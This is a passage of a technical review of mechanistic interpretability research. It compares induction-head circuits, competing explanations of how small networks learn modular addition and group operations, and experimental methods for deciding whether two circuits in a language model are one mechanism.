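These results count against the idea that one set of heads performs every kind of induction. They are much weaker evidence against a shared template, because a model could contain several circuits with the same design, each able to work without the others. Some heads do seem to handle more than one kind of unit. In Llama-2-7B, head 11.2 had the third-highest token copying score, but it also attended to the ends of words and was among the ten strongest FV heads. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some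 heads may copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word.

A more serious problem is that the experiments on variables and functions barely test the matching step. Every example in an ABA prompt indicates A, and every altered sum indicates "+1", so a head could average over all the examples and get the same result as a head that selected the best match. With tokens and words, the context contains many possible successors, and the head has to pick the right one.

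*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes such averaging as a separate design, in which the model encodes the parts of the context, pools them and decodes a prediction. Small transformers that had memorised their training tasks used a "task recognition head" that works this way, while those that generalised used a statistical form of induction head. The pooling design could also generalise, but only under stricter conditions. Since a function vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for individual examples, it fits the pooling design at least as well as induction. The shared template is therefore well supported for tokens, fairly well supported for words, and only weakly supported for variables and functions.

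### What the shared template predicts

Each separate account describes what certain heads do with one kind of unit. The template can be tested because it also predicts how the circuits should resemble each other.

The template predicts that every kind of induction needs an earlier component to mark each unit with what came before it. Without that mark, the model should still represent the unit but fail to find it. Ye and colleagues' experiment on previous-token heads fits this prediction well. For concept induction, researchers could look for a component that marks the end of "windowpane" with the word before it. Moving that mark to another word should make the concept induction head copy that word instead.

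The template also predicts that different tasks can share the later stages of a circuit even if the model must build their units differently. Wessel found some evidence of this in Gemma 2 2B by comparing ABA and ABB with letter puzzles, such as continuing "a b c" to "a b d". The strongest induction-stage head and the strongest retrieval head were the same in both tasks, but the abstraction heads differed. The comparison covers only one model, and Wessel did not repeat the function-vector experiment on the letter puzzles.

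The clearest test would be a prompt that teaches two functions with different cues, such as "=" for sums that are one too high and an arrow for ordinary sums. If the heads match and carry, the model should add one after "=" but not after the arrow. If they pool all the examples, each cue should produce a mixture of the two rules. The test should also include unfamiliar symbols as cues. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* points out that a model can memorise a small fixed set of cues and run the circuit only when one of them appears.

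## Can one algorithm cover the rival circuits found for modular addition?

It is hard to tell whether induction over words, variables and functions is one mechanism, partly because nobody knows in advance which algorithm a language model should use. Modular addition is a much simpler case. A network receives two whole numbers a and b, both smaller than a modulus n, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by n. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

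Small networks trained only on modular addition are convenient for testing explanations. With a modulus of 59 there are just 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can check an explanation against all of them. The networks often show grokking, meaning they first memorise the training examples and only much later start to answer new ones correctly. They presumably end up with a general algorithm rather than a stored table, but researchers have described that algorithm in several conflicting ways.

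### The clock and the pizza

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113, and found that it worked with angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock:

1. The embedding places each number on a circle, with a at (cos wa, sin wa) and b at (cos wb, sin wb). Here w = 2πk/n, and the whole number k is the frequency. An ordinary clock has n = 12 and k = 1.
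2. The network multiplies these coordinates to add the two angles, because cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, and a similar rule holds for the sine.
3. It compares the resulting point with the point for each possible answer c:

clock logit for c = cos(w(a + b − c))

The cosine is at its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A network computes this cosine at several frequencies and adds up the logits, which makes the right answer stand out more.

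Step 2 has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, and attention can do this. Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer with fixed attention weights, which can only add the two vectors before the MLP. It solved the task too, and they proposed that it used a different algorithm, the pizza:

1. The embedding places a and b on a circle, as in the clock.
2. The network averages the two points. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre.
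3. The MLP works out which line the midpoint is on, which is like finding the right slice of a pizza:

pizza logit for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a clock face, it is 1 when a and b are equal, about 0.71 when they are three hours apart, and 0 when they are six hours apart. The midpoint is at the centre for both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, so their sums, 8 and 10, cannot be distinguished on this circle. Circles with other frequencies can help, because two numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

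### Why they looked like different algorithms

The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two vectors, so a small change to a's vector should have the same effect on every logit as the same change to b's vector. In the clock algorithm, the two effects generally differ. Zhong and colleagues compared the effects by their cosine similarity, which averaged 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in an ordinary one. They also defined "distance irrelevance", which runs from 0 to 1 and is low if the correct answer's logit depends mainly on a − b, as it does in the pizza formula. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

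They then removed all but one circle from the embeddings. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the remaining logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. This network's accuracy dropped to zero at certain values of a − b, whereas the ordinary network's did not depend on a − b.

When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these two extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched only at higher attention strengths. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms, and only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had clearly circular embeddings. These results suggested that networks could learn many different algorithms even for a very simple task.

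### A first attempt at unification

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) treated modular addition as one example of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, where the result is also in the set. One element changes nothing when combined with any other, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and the placement of brackets in a longer combination does not affect the result. The numbers from 0 to n − 1 form a group under addition modulo n. So do the 120 ways of reordering five objects, a group called S5, in which combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

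A representation ρ gives each element a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements produces the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, ρ(a) can be a rotation by the angle wa. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks convert a and b into matrices, multiply them, and compare the product with every possible answer:

logit for c = tr(ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c)⁻¹)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. It is largest when the product of the three matrices is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. The right answer always makes the product the identity. For rotations, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case of the general algorithm, which is called group composition via representations.

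In a one-layer network trained on S5, the traces for two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Networks from different training runs learned different representations in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues called this weak universality because the networks followed the same principle but had different circuits.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture on the same group but reached a different explanation, based on subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, and combining each of its elements with the same element of the group produces a coset. In addition modulo 6, {0, 3} is a subgroup, and its cosets are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. In S5, the reorderings that leave object 5 in place form a subgroup, and those that move object 1 to place 5 form one of its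 cosets.

In this account, a typical neuron tests whether the combined reordering moves a particular object to a particular place. Each input contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron, depending on which coset it belongs to, and the two contributions cancel only when the combined reordering makes that move. The neuron then applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A positive output therefore means that the object does not end up in that place. Negative sums also produce an output of zero, so other neurons with the signs reversed have to detect them. Together, the tests for all 25 combinations of object and place identify each of the 120 reorderings.

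In the 228 networks that Stander and colleagues trained on S5 and on the reorderings of six objects, over 99% of neurons had inputs that clustered by coset. Changing the sign of one input's contributions reduced accuracy on S5 from nearly 100% to 0%, but changing both signs did no harm, as expected from the cancellation. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss. Group composition via representations gives no reason to expect this improvement, but it makes sense if neurons lose useful information when they discard negative sums.

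Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the simplest representation, which only records whether a reordering is odd or even. They argued that the logits resemble traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that c shares with the right answer. Two teams had studied the same kind of weights and described different algorithms, each supported by experiments.

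### How ρ-sets combine the two explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both descriptions of the neurons were correct but incomplete. In their account, the neurons work with a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange among themselves. The simplest useful example for S5 is a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Reordering the five objects that S5 permutes reorders the vectors in the same way.

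A neuron built from a ρ-set uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It also has the same input for every element of a coset, as Stander and colleagues had observed, because all those elements move a given vector to the same position. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the function by which a neuron reads one of its inputs has both properties, it must come from a ρ-set.

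Their main addition concerns how the neurons work together. There is a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors u and v in the set, and p is a fixed vector that all the pairs share:

logit for c = − sum over u, v of [u · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v] × ReLU(p · (u − v))

When c is the right answer, a⁻¹cb⁻¹ is the element that changes nothing, so the first bracket becomes u · v. This is largest when u and v are the same vector, but then u − v is zero and the neuron contributes nothing. The neurons therefore don't make their largest subtractions from the right answer's logit. Wu and colleagues proved that, for some representations, this logit is always the highest.

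The account also explains a puzzle from the earlier work: why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations of S5 much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set for the more common representation has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has 10 vectors and needs 100.

### Testing an explanation by the accuracy it guarantees

Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by using them to prove how accurate a network is. The proof has four steps:

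1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the trained network.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's logit is above all the others in the idealised version.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count an input as correct if the gap in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3.

The share of inputs that pass is the guaranteed accuracy. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would also prove its accuracy, but without any explanation, so a proof based on a good explanation should take less time. The ρ-set account saves time because its idealised network has the same gap on every input, and one run is enough to find it. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5:

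| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | – |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% | – |

The 50.4% average combines guarantees close to 100% for about half the networks with guarantees of 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the account, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. They identified these departures only after seeing which proofs had failed, so the 91.7% benefits somewhat from hindsight. Every network, including those that the ρ-set account could not explain, drew on single representations and clustered by coset, so these two patterns are not enough to establish which algorithm a network uses.

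The 0% guarantee for cosets does not refute the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal explanation into a formal proof, and they acknowledge that they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions in doing so. A high guarantee would still be strong support for an explanation. The causal experiments by Stander and colleagues had a different problem, because they could favor the coset explanation even when it was wrong. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the coset explanation cannot describe, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

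### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, returned to modular addition and proposed that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They based it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, 91 = 7 × 13. Suppose that the answer modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13:

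- 3 modulo 7 allows 3, 10, 17, 24, 31 and so on.
- 10 modulo 13 allows 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on.

The only number below 91 on both lists is 10. Each list is a coset, so a network could find the answer by working out which cosets contain it and where they overlap.

A neuron whose input follows a cosine wave can pick out cosets if the wave's frequency divides the modulus. With a modulus of 66 and a frequency of 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value for all numbers in a coset, which are those with the same remainder modulo 6. With a modulus of 59, which is prime, no wave repeats before it has covered all 59 numbers.

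For such cases, McCracken and colleagues defined approximate cosets. With a modulus of 59 and a frequency of 15, adding 1 to a number advances the wave by 15/59 of a cycle. Adding 4 advances it by 60/59, which is one full cycle plus 1/59, so the wave returns almost to where it was. The numbers 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 therefore form an approximate coset around 20.

If this wave peaks at 20 with a value of 1, its value is about −0.03 at 21 but 0.99 at 24, so it clearly separates 20 from 21 but barely separates 20 from 24. A second wave, with a frequency of 22, also peaks at 20 but is close to −1 at 24. The two waves add up to 2 at 20 and about 0 at 24. With enough frequencies, only the right answer is near the peak of every wave.

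This description covers both the clock and the pizza because both produce waves that peak at the right answer, and it does not specify whether the network multiplies coordinates or averages them. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of connections, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the data in a linked list or a queue.

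To test the description, McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, trained under a wide range of settings. The networks mostly kept their perfect accuracy. A wave in a plus a wave in b was enough for the first layer, while the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. They also explained that the embeddings had not looked circular to Zhong and colleagues because the plots combined one direction from each of two frequencies, which distorts the circles.

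The comparison with the theorem is fairly loose. McCracken and colleagues proved that first-layer neurons activate on approximate cosets, but they note that this is true of any neuron that follows a wave, so the proof adds little to the evidence that neurons follow waves. An approximate coset can also be very large. The wave with a frequency of 15 is positive for 29 of the 59 numbers, whereas a remainder modulo 7 narrows the possibilities to one number in seven. Networks trained with a modulus of 66 did prefer frequencies that give exact cosets. But McCracken and colleagues observed that networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that gave none, and that the two kinds of neuron behaved alike.

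### How many frequencies does a network need?

McCracken and colleagues also estimated how many frequencies are enough. They modelled the logit for c as the sum of m clock terms with randomly chosen frequencies, so the right answer has a logit of m. With a probability of at least q, every wrong answer is lower by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2q)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For q = 0.5 and δ ≈ 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln n. Five frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59, and nine for a modulus of 4,999, to give at least an even chance that every wrong answer scores at least about 16% below the right one. These figures are rough because the derivation uses several approximations.

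McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in trained networks with moduli from 3 to 4,999, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts very closely, as predicted. The formula explains why a few frequencies are enough, but not why networks would learn only a few, since extra frequencies would separate the answers further. One-layer MLPs without a trainable embedding learn every possible frequency, about n/2. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

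Because Stander and colleagues had found cosets in networks trained on permutations, McCracken and colleagues also conjectured that networks use approximate cosets for every group. But they experimented only with modular addition, and the work on ρ-sets suggests that an account based on cosets alone leaves out much of what networks trained on S5 do.

### From a torus to a circle

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, compared the clock and the pizza more directly. Each input corresponds to a point on a circle, so a pair of inputs corresponds to a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Modular addition maps each point on the torus to a point on a single circle. They hypothesize that all these networks approximate this map but form intermediate representations with different shapes.

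The shape depends on the neurons in the first layer, whose inputs have the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron of a given frequency, those neurons encode only the sum of the two points, and their inputs form a flat disc, as in the pizza circuit. If φ and ψ are independent, the neurons encode the two points separately, and their inputs form a torus in four dimensions. Adding the coordinates of the two points flattens the torus into the disc.

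Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied this analysis to Zhong and colleagues' two published example networks, one for each algorithm. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation among neurons of the same frequency, and the points formed a disc. The standard example of the clock algorithm therefore looked like the pizza algorithm at this stage. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same tendency towards equal phases in hundreds of other transformers, whether their attention was fixed or ordinary. Only MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side typically formed a torus.

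They also proved that neurons of this form cannot produce the clock's circle in the first layer. This is expected because the formula adds a function of a to a function of b, while the clock needs products of the two. The main evidence is how well the formula fits trained neurons, and the fit is not perfect. With ordinary attention, a few neurons also contained a wave in a + b, which suggests that attention performs some of the clock's multiplication.

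### How the MLP doubles an angle

In the pizza, the midpoint is at an angle of w(a + b)/2, and the MLP has to double this to get the right answer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained how a layer of ReLU neurons can do this in transformers with fixed attention. Leaving aside the pizza's extra factor, each neuron has its own phase φ and computes ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)). It then adds to the logit for c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). With infinitely many neurons, one for every phase, the total would be

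∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. A real network has only finitely many neurons, and each acts like one of the rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve.

In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, which had 512 neurons and four frequencies, the estimate was off by only 3–5%. The upper limit on the error that they could calculate from the weights, without running the network on every input, was much higher, at 48–70%. The explanation therefore doesn't fully account for how well the neurons are arranged. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, each neuron's main frequency was the same in its input and output. In these networks, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

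The logits of the main network were a surprise. With fixed attention it should have been a pizza, but the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits and the pizza formula only 86%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second wave in most neurons, with twice the main frequency. Apart from a constant, this wave contributes

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the pizza's factor is 0 but the second wave's factor, −cos(w(a − b)), is 1, so the second wave helps most where the pizza fails. If the second wave were half as strong as the main wave, the combined factor would stay between 0.5 and 0.75 for all inputs, while the pizza's factor ranges from 0 to 1. The logits would then depend much less on a − b, which would make them more like a clock's.

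Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles with doubled frequencies, which they called accompanying pizzas, but thought these hardly affected the final predictions. They isolated one circle at a time before fitting the two formulas. This would have removed the doubled wave, which may be why the pizza formula did so much better in their tests.

### Are the clock and the pizza still different mechanisms?

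The clock and the pizza are different as ideal algorithms, because the clock multiplies coordinates and the pizza averages them. In trained networks, the difference seems to be one of degree. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the two measures that Zhong and colleagues had used, but on every combination of a, b and c. The scores of networks with ordinary attention were spread over a wide range, and neither measure could always distinguish these networks from ones with fixed attention. But on average, the two kinds of network differed clearly in how symmetrically they responded to changes in a and b. The claim that both implement the same algorithm through equivalent representations is therefore a little too strong.

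The replacement experiments suggest that the clock's multiplication is often unnecessary. McCracken and colleagues took transformers with ordinary attention and replaced their first-layer neurons with fitted waves that contained no products of a and b. Many of these networks still answered every input correctly. Some may do a little multiplication in their attention heads without needing it.

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem covers both the clock and the pizza because it leaves out how the network produces each wave, but some predictions depend on that detail. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, one network failed at particular values of a − b and the other did not. The clock and pizza formulas can predict this difference, but the theorem cannot, because it describes both networks in the same way. It also does not give the number of neurons each frequency needs.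 All of these networks learned a single task, so the results may not carry over to addition in large language models, where several mechanisms may work together.

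## When are two different circuits the same mechanism?

Networks trained on modular addition are so small that researchers can write out the candidate algorithms and compare their formulas. Even there, whether the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm depends on the level of detail. For a language model, researchers usually have only two circuits, often found with different prompts, and must decide by experiment whether these are one mechanism or two. They can test three things:

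- Shared components: do the two circuits use the same heads, MLPs and connections?
- Transfer: does a circuit found under one condition also work under the other?
- Interchangeable internal states: can an activation from one condition replace the matching activation in the other, with the expected effect on the output?

Comparing circuits by their parts and comparing them by what they do can give different answers. Two circuits may share few connections and still work on each other's inputs, while two tasks may use mostly the same components for different purposes.

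The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60, the index is 60/140, or about 0.43.

### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher proposes where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented. An interchange intervention, which is a form of activation patching, then copies the activations at one of these places from a run on one input into a run on another. The researcher makes the same replacement in the algorithm to predict the network's output, then checks whether the actual output matches.

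Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm adds the first two and then the third. The researcher runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6, copies the activations at the place that should hold the first sum, and inserts them at the same place in a run on 1 + 2 + 3. The first sum should change from 3 to 9, so the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. An answer of 6 would mean the place has no effect on the output, and an answer of 15 would suggest that it holds the whole sum.

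Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of activation swaps that give the predicted output. A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers often use distributed alignment search to learn which directions in the activations to swap.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a simple logic task in *Bucketing the Good Apples* to show that a single average can hide large differences between inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "(P and Q) or R", which it did with 99.7% accuracy. When they swapped activations between inputs at one place in the network to change the final answer, the swap worked about 78% of the time. They then linked every pair of inputs for which the swap worked in both directions, and looked for groups in which almost all pairs were linked.

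The inputs fell into two groups. When "P and Q" was false, the answer was R, so a place that held only R appeared to hold the answer. When "P and Q" was true, the answer was always "true", so swapping activations within that group was not supposed to change it. Swaps within each group scored highly, but swaps between the groups did not. An explanation can therefore pass separate tests under two conditions without describing anything the two have in common. To support a claim of unification, researchers have to swap activations between the conditions.

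### Different circuits with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* made an unusually thorough comparison by using all three tests on a single copying task. Each prompt had five tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens and the first five tokens again, after which the model should predict the target. The researchers drew the tokens from one of four bands, based on their frequency in the model's training data, and matched word lengths across bands. A fifth condition, the control, mixed the bands in their natural proportions. The copying rule is the same for rare and common words, so any real difference in mechanism would have to come from the model.

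The researchers found the circuits with ACDC, an automated method that goes through a network's connections and drops each one that hardly affects the output. To test a connection, ACDC replaces the value it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random tokens replace the second copy of the five tokens. They ran ACDC on three separate sets of prompts for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

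In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits from different frequency bands had nothing to do with word frequency. Their average Jaccard index was only 0.37, but two circuits from the same band had an index of only 0.39. The circuits had at first looked specialised because of this low overlap and because of differences in size and transfer. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger than circuits for common ones, and they transferred better. In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common ones, compared with 71.7% in the other direction.

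The researchers then took the connections that ACDC had selected in only one condition and added them to those it had selected in all five. If the added connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly with the condition they came from. The measure was

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the original condition

In the largest model, the connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the other conditions, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in the smallest model. The same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

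On their own, the connections shared by all five conditions (the strict core) kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. A looser core of connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Much of the strict core was the familiar induction circuit. In the largest model, the strict core included all 25 heads that attended from the end of the prompt to the answer.

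The researchers call this pattern phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in function. Redundancy is the likely cause. If information can reach the output by several routes, ACDC only has to keep one of them, and a small difference in the prompts can determine which. The experiments do not establish whether the model has several complete pathways or ACDC picks out different parts of one.

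The swaps of internal states also favoured a single mechanism, though this evidence is weaker than it looks. When the researchers copied the residual stream at the end of the prompt from one band to another, the four larger models gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Swaps within a band had almost the same effect. But the researchers swapped the whole vector at the layer where swaps worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. By then the vector may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would work however the model had found it. The case for one mechanism therefore depends mainly on transfer.

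The connections worked slightly better, by 1.6 to 2.9 points, in the condition they came from. This advantage disappeared when the researchers set the removed connections to zero, but doing so also left the larger models almost unable to do the task, so the test could hardly have detected an advantage. Replacing removed activations with averages disrupted the models less and again gave no significant advantage. However, rare words do seem to make the models settle on their prediction in later layers, as measured by the logit lens.

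In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, transfer efficiency was 94–99% across three bands. Circuits for rare words were not consistently bigger, so that part of the pattern may be specific to copying.

### Could these tests detect two real mechanisms?

High transfer would mean little if every pair of circuits showed it, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A single token at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to copy from the context by literal induction. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the context and look up the current token in a table it had memorised during training.

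Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised table, and removing MLPs did the reverse. This confirmed that the rules used different parts of the network before anyone searched for circuits. The same procedure then gave very different results from those for word frequency:

| Measure | Frequency bands, five Pythia models | Two rules, six small models |
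|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, same condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Jaccard index, different conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 81% to 97% | About −6% |

The negative figure means that connections specific to one rule slightly harmed the other. The tests can thus detect two mechanisms that are clearly separate, but a large model that mixes two mechanisms in the same layers would be harder to test. In all the circuits, each connection is also either present or absent for the whole prompt, so the tests could miss a difference in where in the prompt the model uses it.

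### How the evaluation can hide the difference

The result also depends on what researchers leave intact when they test a circuit. If a circuit includes two of the 100 connections out of a head, edge-level evaluation preserves only those two, while source-level evaluation preserves all 100 because the head belongs to the circuit.

When the researchers tested the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy was 22 points higher under source-level evaluation than under edge-level evaluation in the smallest model, and 85 points higher in the largest. An incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly perfect at source level. Wang and colleagues' sufficiency test of the IOI circuit has a similar weakness, because it involved keeping or ablating whole heads rather than single connections.

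This matters for unification because connections outside both circuits can make a source-level transfer test succeed. The two accounts may then seem to describe one mechanism when both omit the connections responsible for the result.

Low overlap between two circuits is weak evidence against unifying them. Mahale's IOI circuits overlap little, for example, but that alone does not show that they perform different computations. To find out, researchers would have to run each circuit under the conditions that produced the other.

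### The same heads on a different task

Two tasks that share components don't necessarily share a mechanism. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared IOI with a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium. The prompt gives a worked example, then describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

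Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits by path patching and kept the 2% of heads that mattered most at each step. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both. On both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads later copy one item from the context to the output. The circuits differ in how the model chooses that item. In IOI, inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name. In the colour task, "content gatherer" heads collect information from the question and direct the mover heads towards the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the relevant words in the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what random guessing among the three colours would give.

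Even without this interference, GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time, though it always chose one of the three colours in the question. The inhibition heads were active but attended to all three colours about equally, so Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no answer that had been right became wrong.

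The gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the intervention itself specified which colours were wrong. The negative mover head lowers the logit of any token it attends to, and redirecting it alone to those colours raised accuracy to 78.1%. The response of the mover heads, further along the circuit, is better evidence. After the researchers changed the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the IOI circuit.

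The experiment supports a broad account of copying and shows that inhibition heads can control it on a new task. But the model normally selects the colour on this task in another way, so the unification covers only one stage of the circuit.

### Components that every task needs

Overlap between two tasks' circuits is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuits of unrelated tasks would overlap. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared six tasks (addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions) in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of its examples.

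They asked how much of a typical example's circuit the task circuit covers, and whether removing a task's own circuit does more harm than removing another task's. They used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effects of patching from gradients instead of patching each component separately:

| Unit | Share of an example's circuit covered (EAP-IG, RelP) | Extra accuracy lost when the circuit is the task's own (EAP-IG, RelP) |
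|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6%, 78.4% | 0.7 points, 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4 points, 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were stable across examples, but removing the circuit for one task, such as addition, could hurt performance on science questions about as much as removing the circuit for science questions. On most tasks, removing these components did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type, so they do matter, but to many tasks at once. Neurons, by contrast, were specific to a task but rarely recurred from one example to the next.

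In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits found with EAP-IG. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads. One head gave about three-quarters of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, which often means that a head is idle. Another attended mostly to the prompt itself, including the digits in the addition task and the names in IOI. Li and Subramani suggest that the MLP blocks do general work, such as retrieving knowledge or converting tokens into a useful form, but they did not examine these blocks.

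A shared MLP block may also do different things for different tasks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, and the neuron circuits for unrelated tasks hardly overlapped. We therefore learn little about the computation from knowing that two circuits share a block.

The choice of method had a surprisingly large effect on how much circuits overlapped. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an index of 0.23. Overlap is therefore informative only when researchers use one method throughout and include an unrelated task for comparison.

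Only some of these problems apply to the overlap that Merullo and colleagues found. They counted only attention heads, so MLP blocks cannot explain it. They also point out that the IOI circuit shares essentially no heads with GPT-2 Small's circuit for deciding which of two numbers is greater. And they intervened on the heads, which gives more information than counting them.

### A common core with narrower parts around it

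Some cases fall between one mechanism and many. Language models tend to reuse tokens from the context even when they are irrelevant, which is called contextual entrainment. For example, a model asked for the capital of China is more likely to answer "Tokyo" if the prompt first states that the capital of Japan is Tokyo. In 2025, Niu and colleagues found attention heads whose removal reduces this effect. They described the heads as largely specific to the relation in the prompt, such as country and capital, with some overlap between the heads for different relations.

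In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied that overlap in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. They used 19 relations in four families, including parts and wholes, attributes such as colour, and categories such as kinds of animal. For each relation, they trained a mask to find the 80 heads whose removal best restored the model's preference for the right answer over the distracting one. They also searched on a mixture of all the relations to find a global set of 80.

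They measured success with the margin, the logit of the right answer minus that of the distracting one:

recovery = (margin after removing the heads − margin with the distraction) / (margin without the distraction − margin with it)

If the distraction lowers the margin from 5 to 1, and removing the heads brings it back to 4, recovery is 0.75. The results, averaged over the four families, were as follows:

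| The 80 heads removed | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Found on a mixture of all relations | 1.46 |
| Found on the tested relation alone | 1.40 |
| Found on relations from the same family | 1.31 |
| From the family search, excluding the global set | 0.96 |
| Rarely found by searches on single relations | 0.08 |

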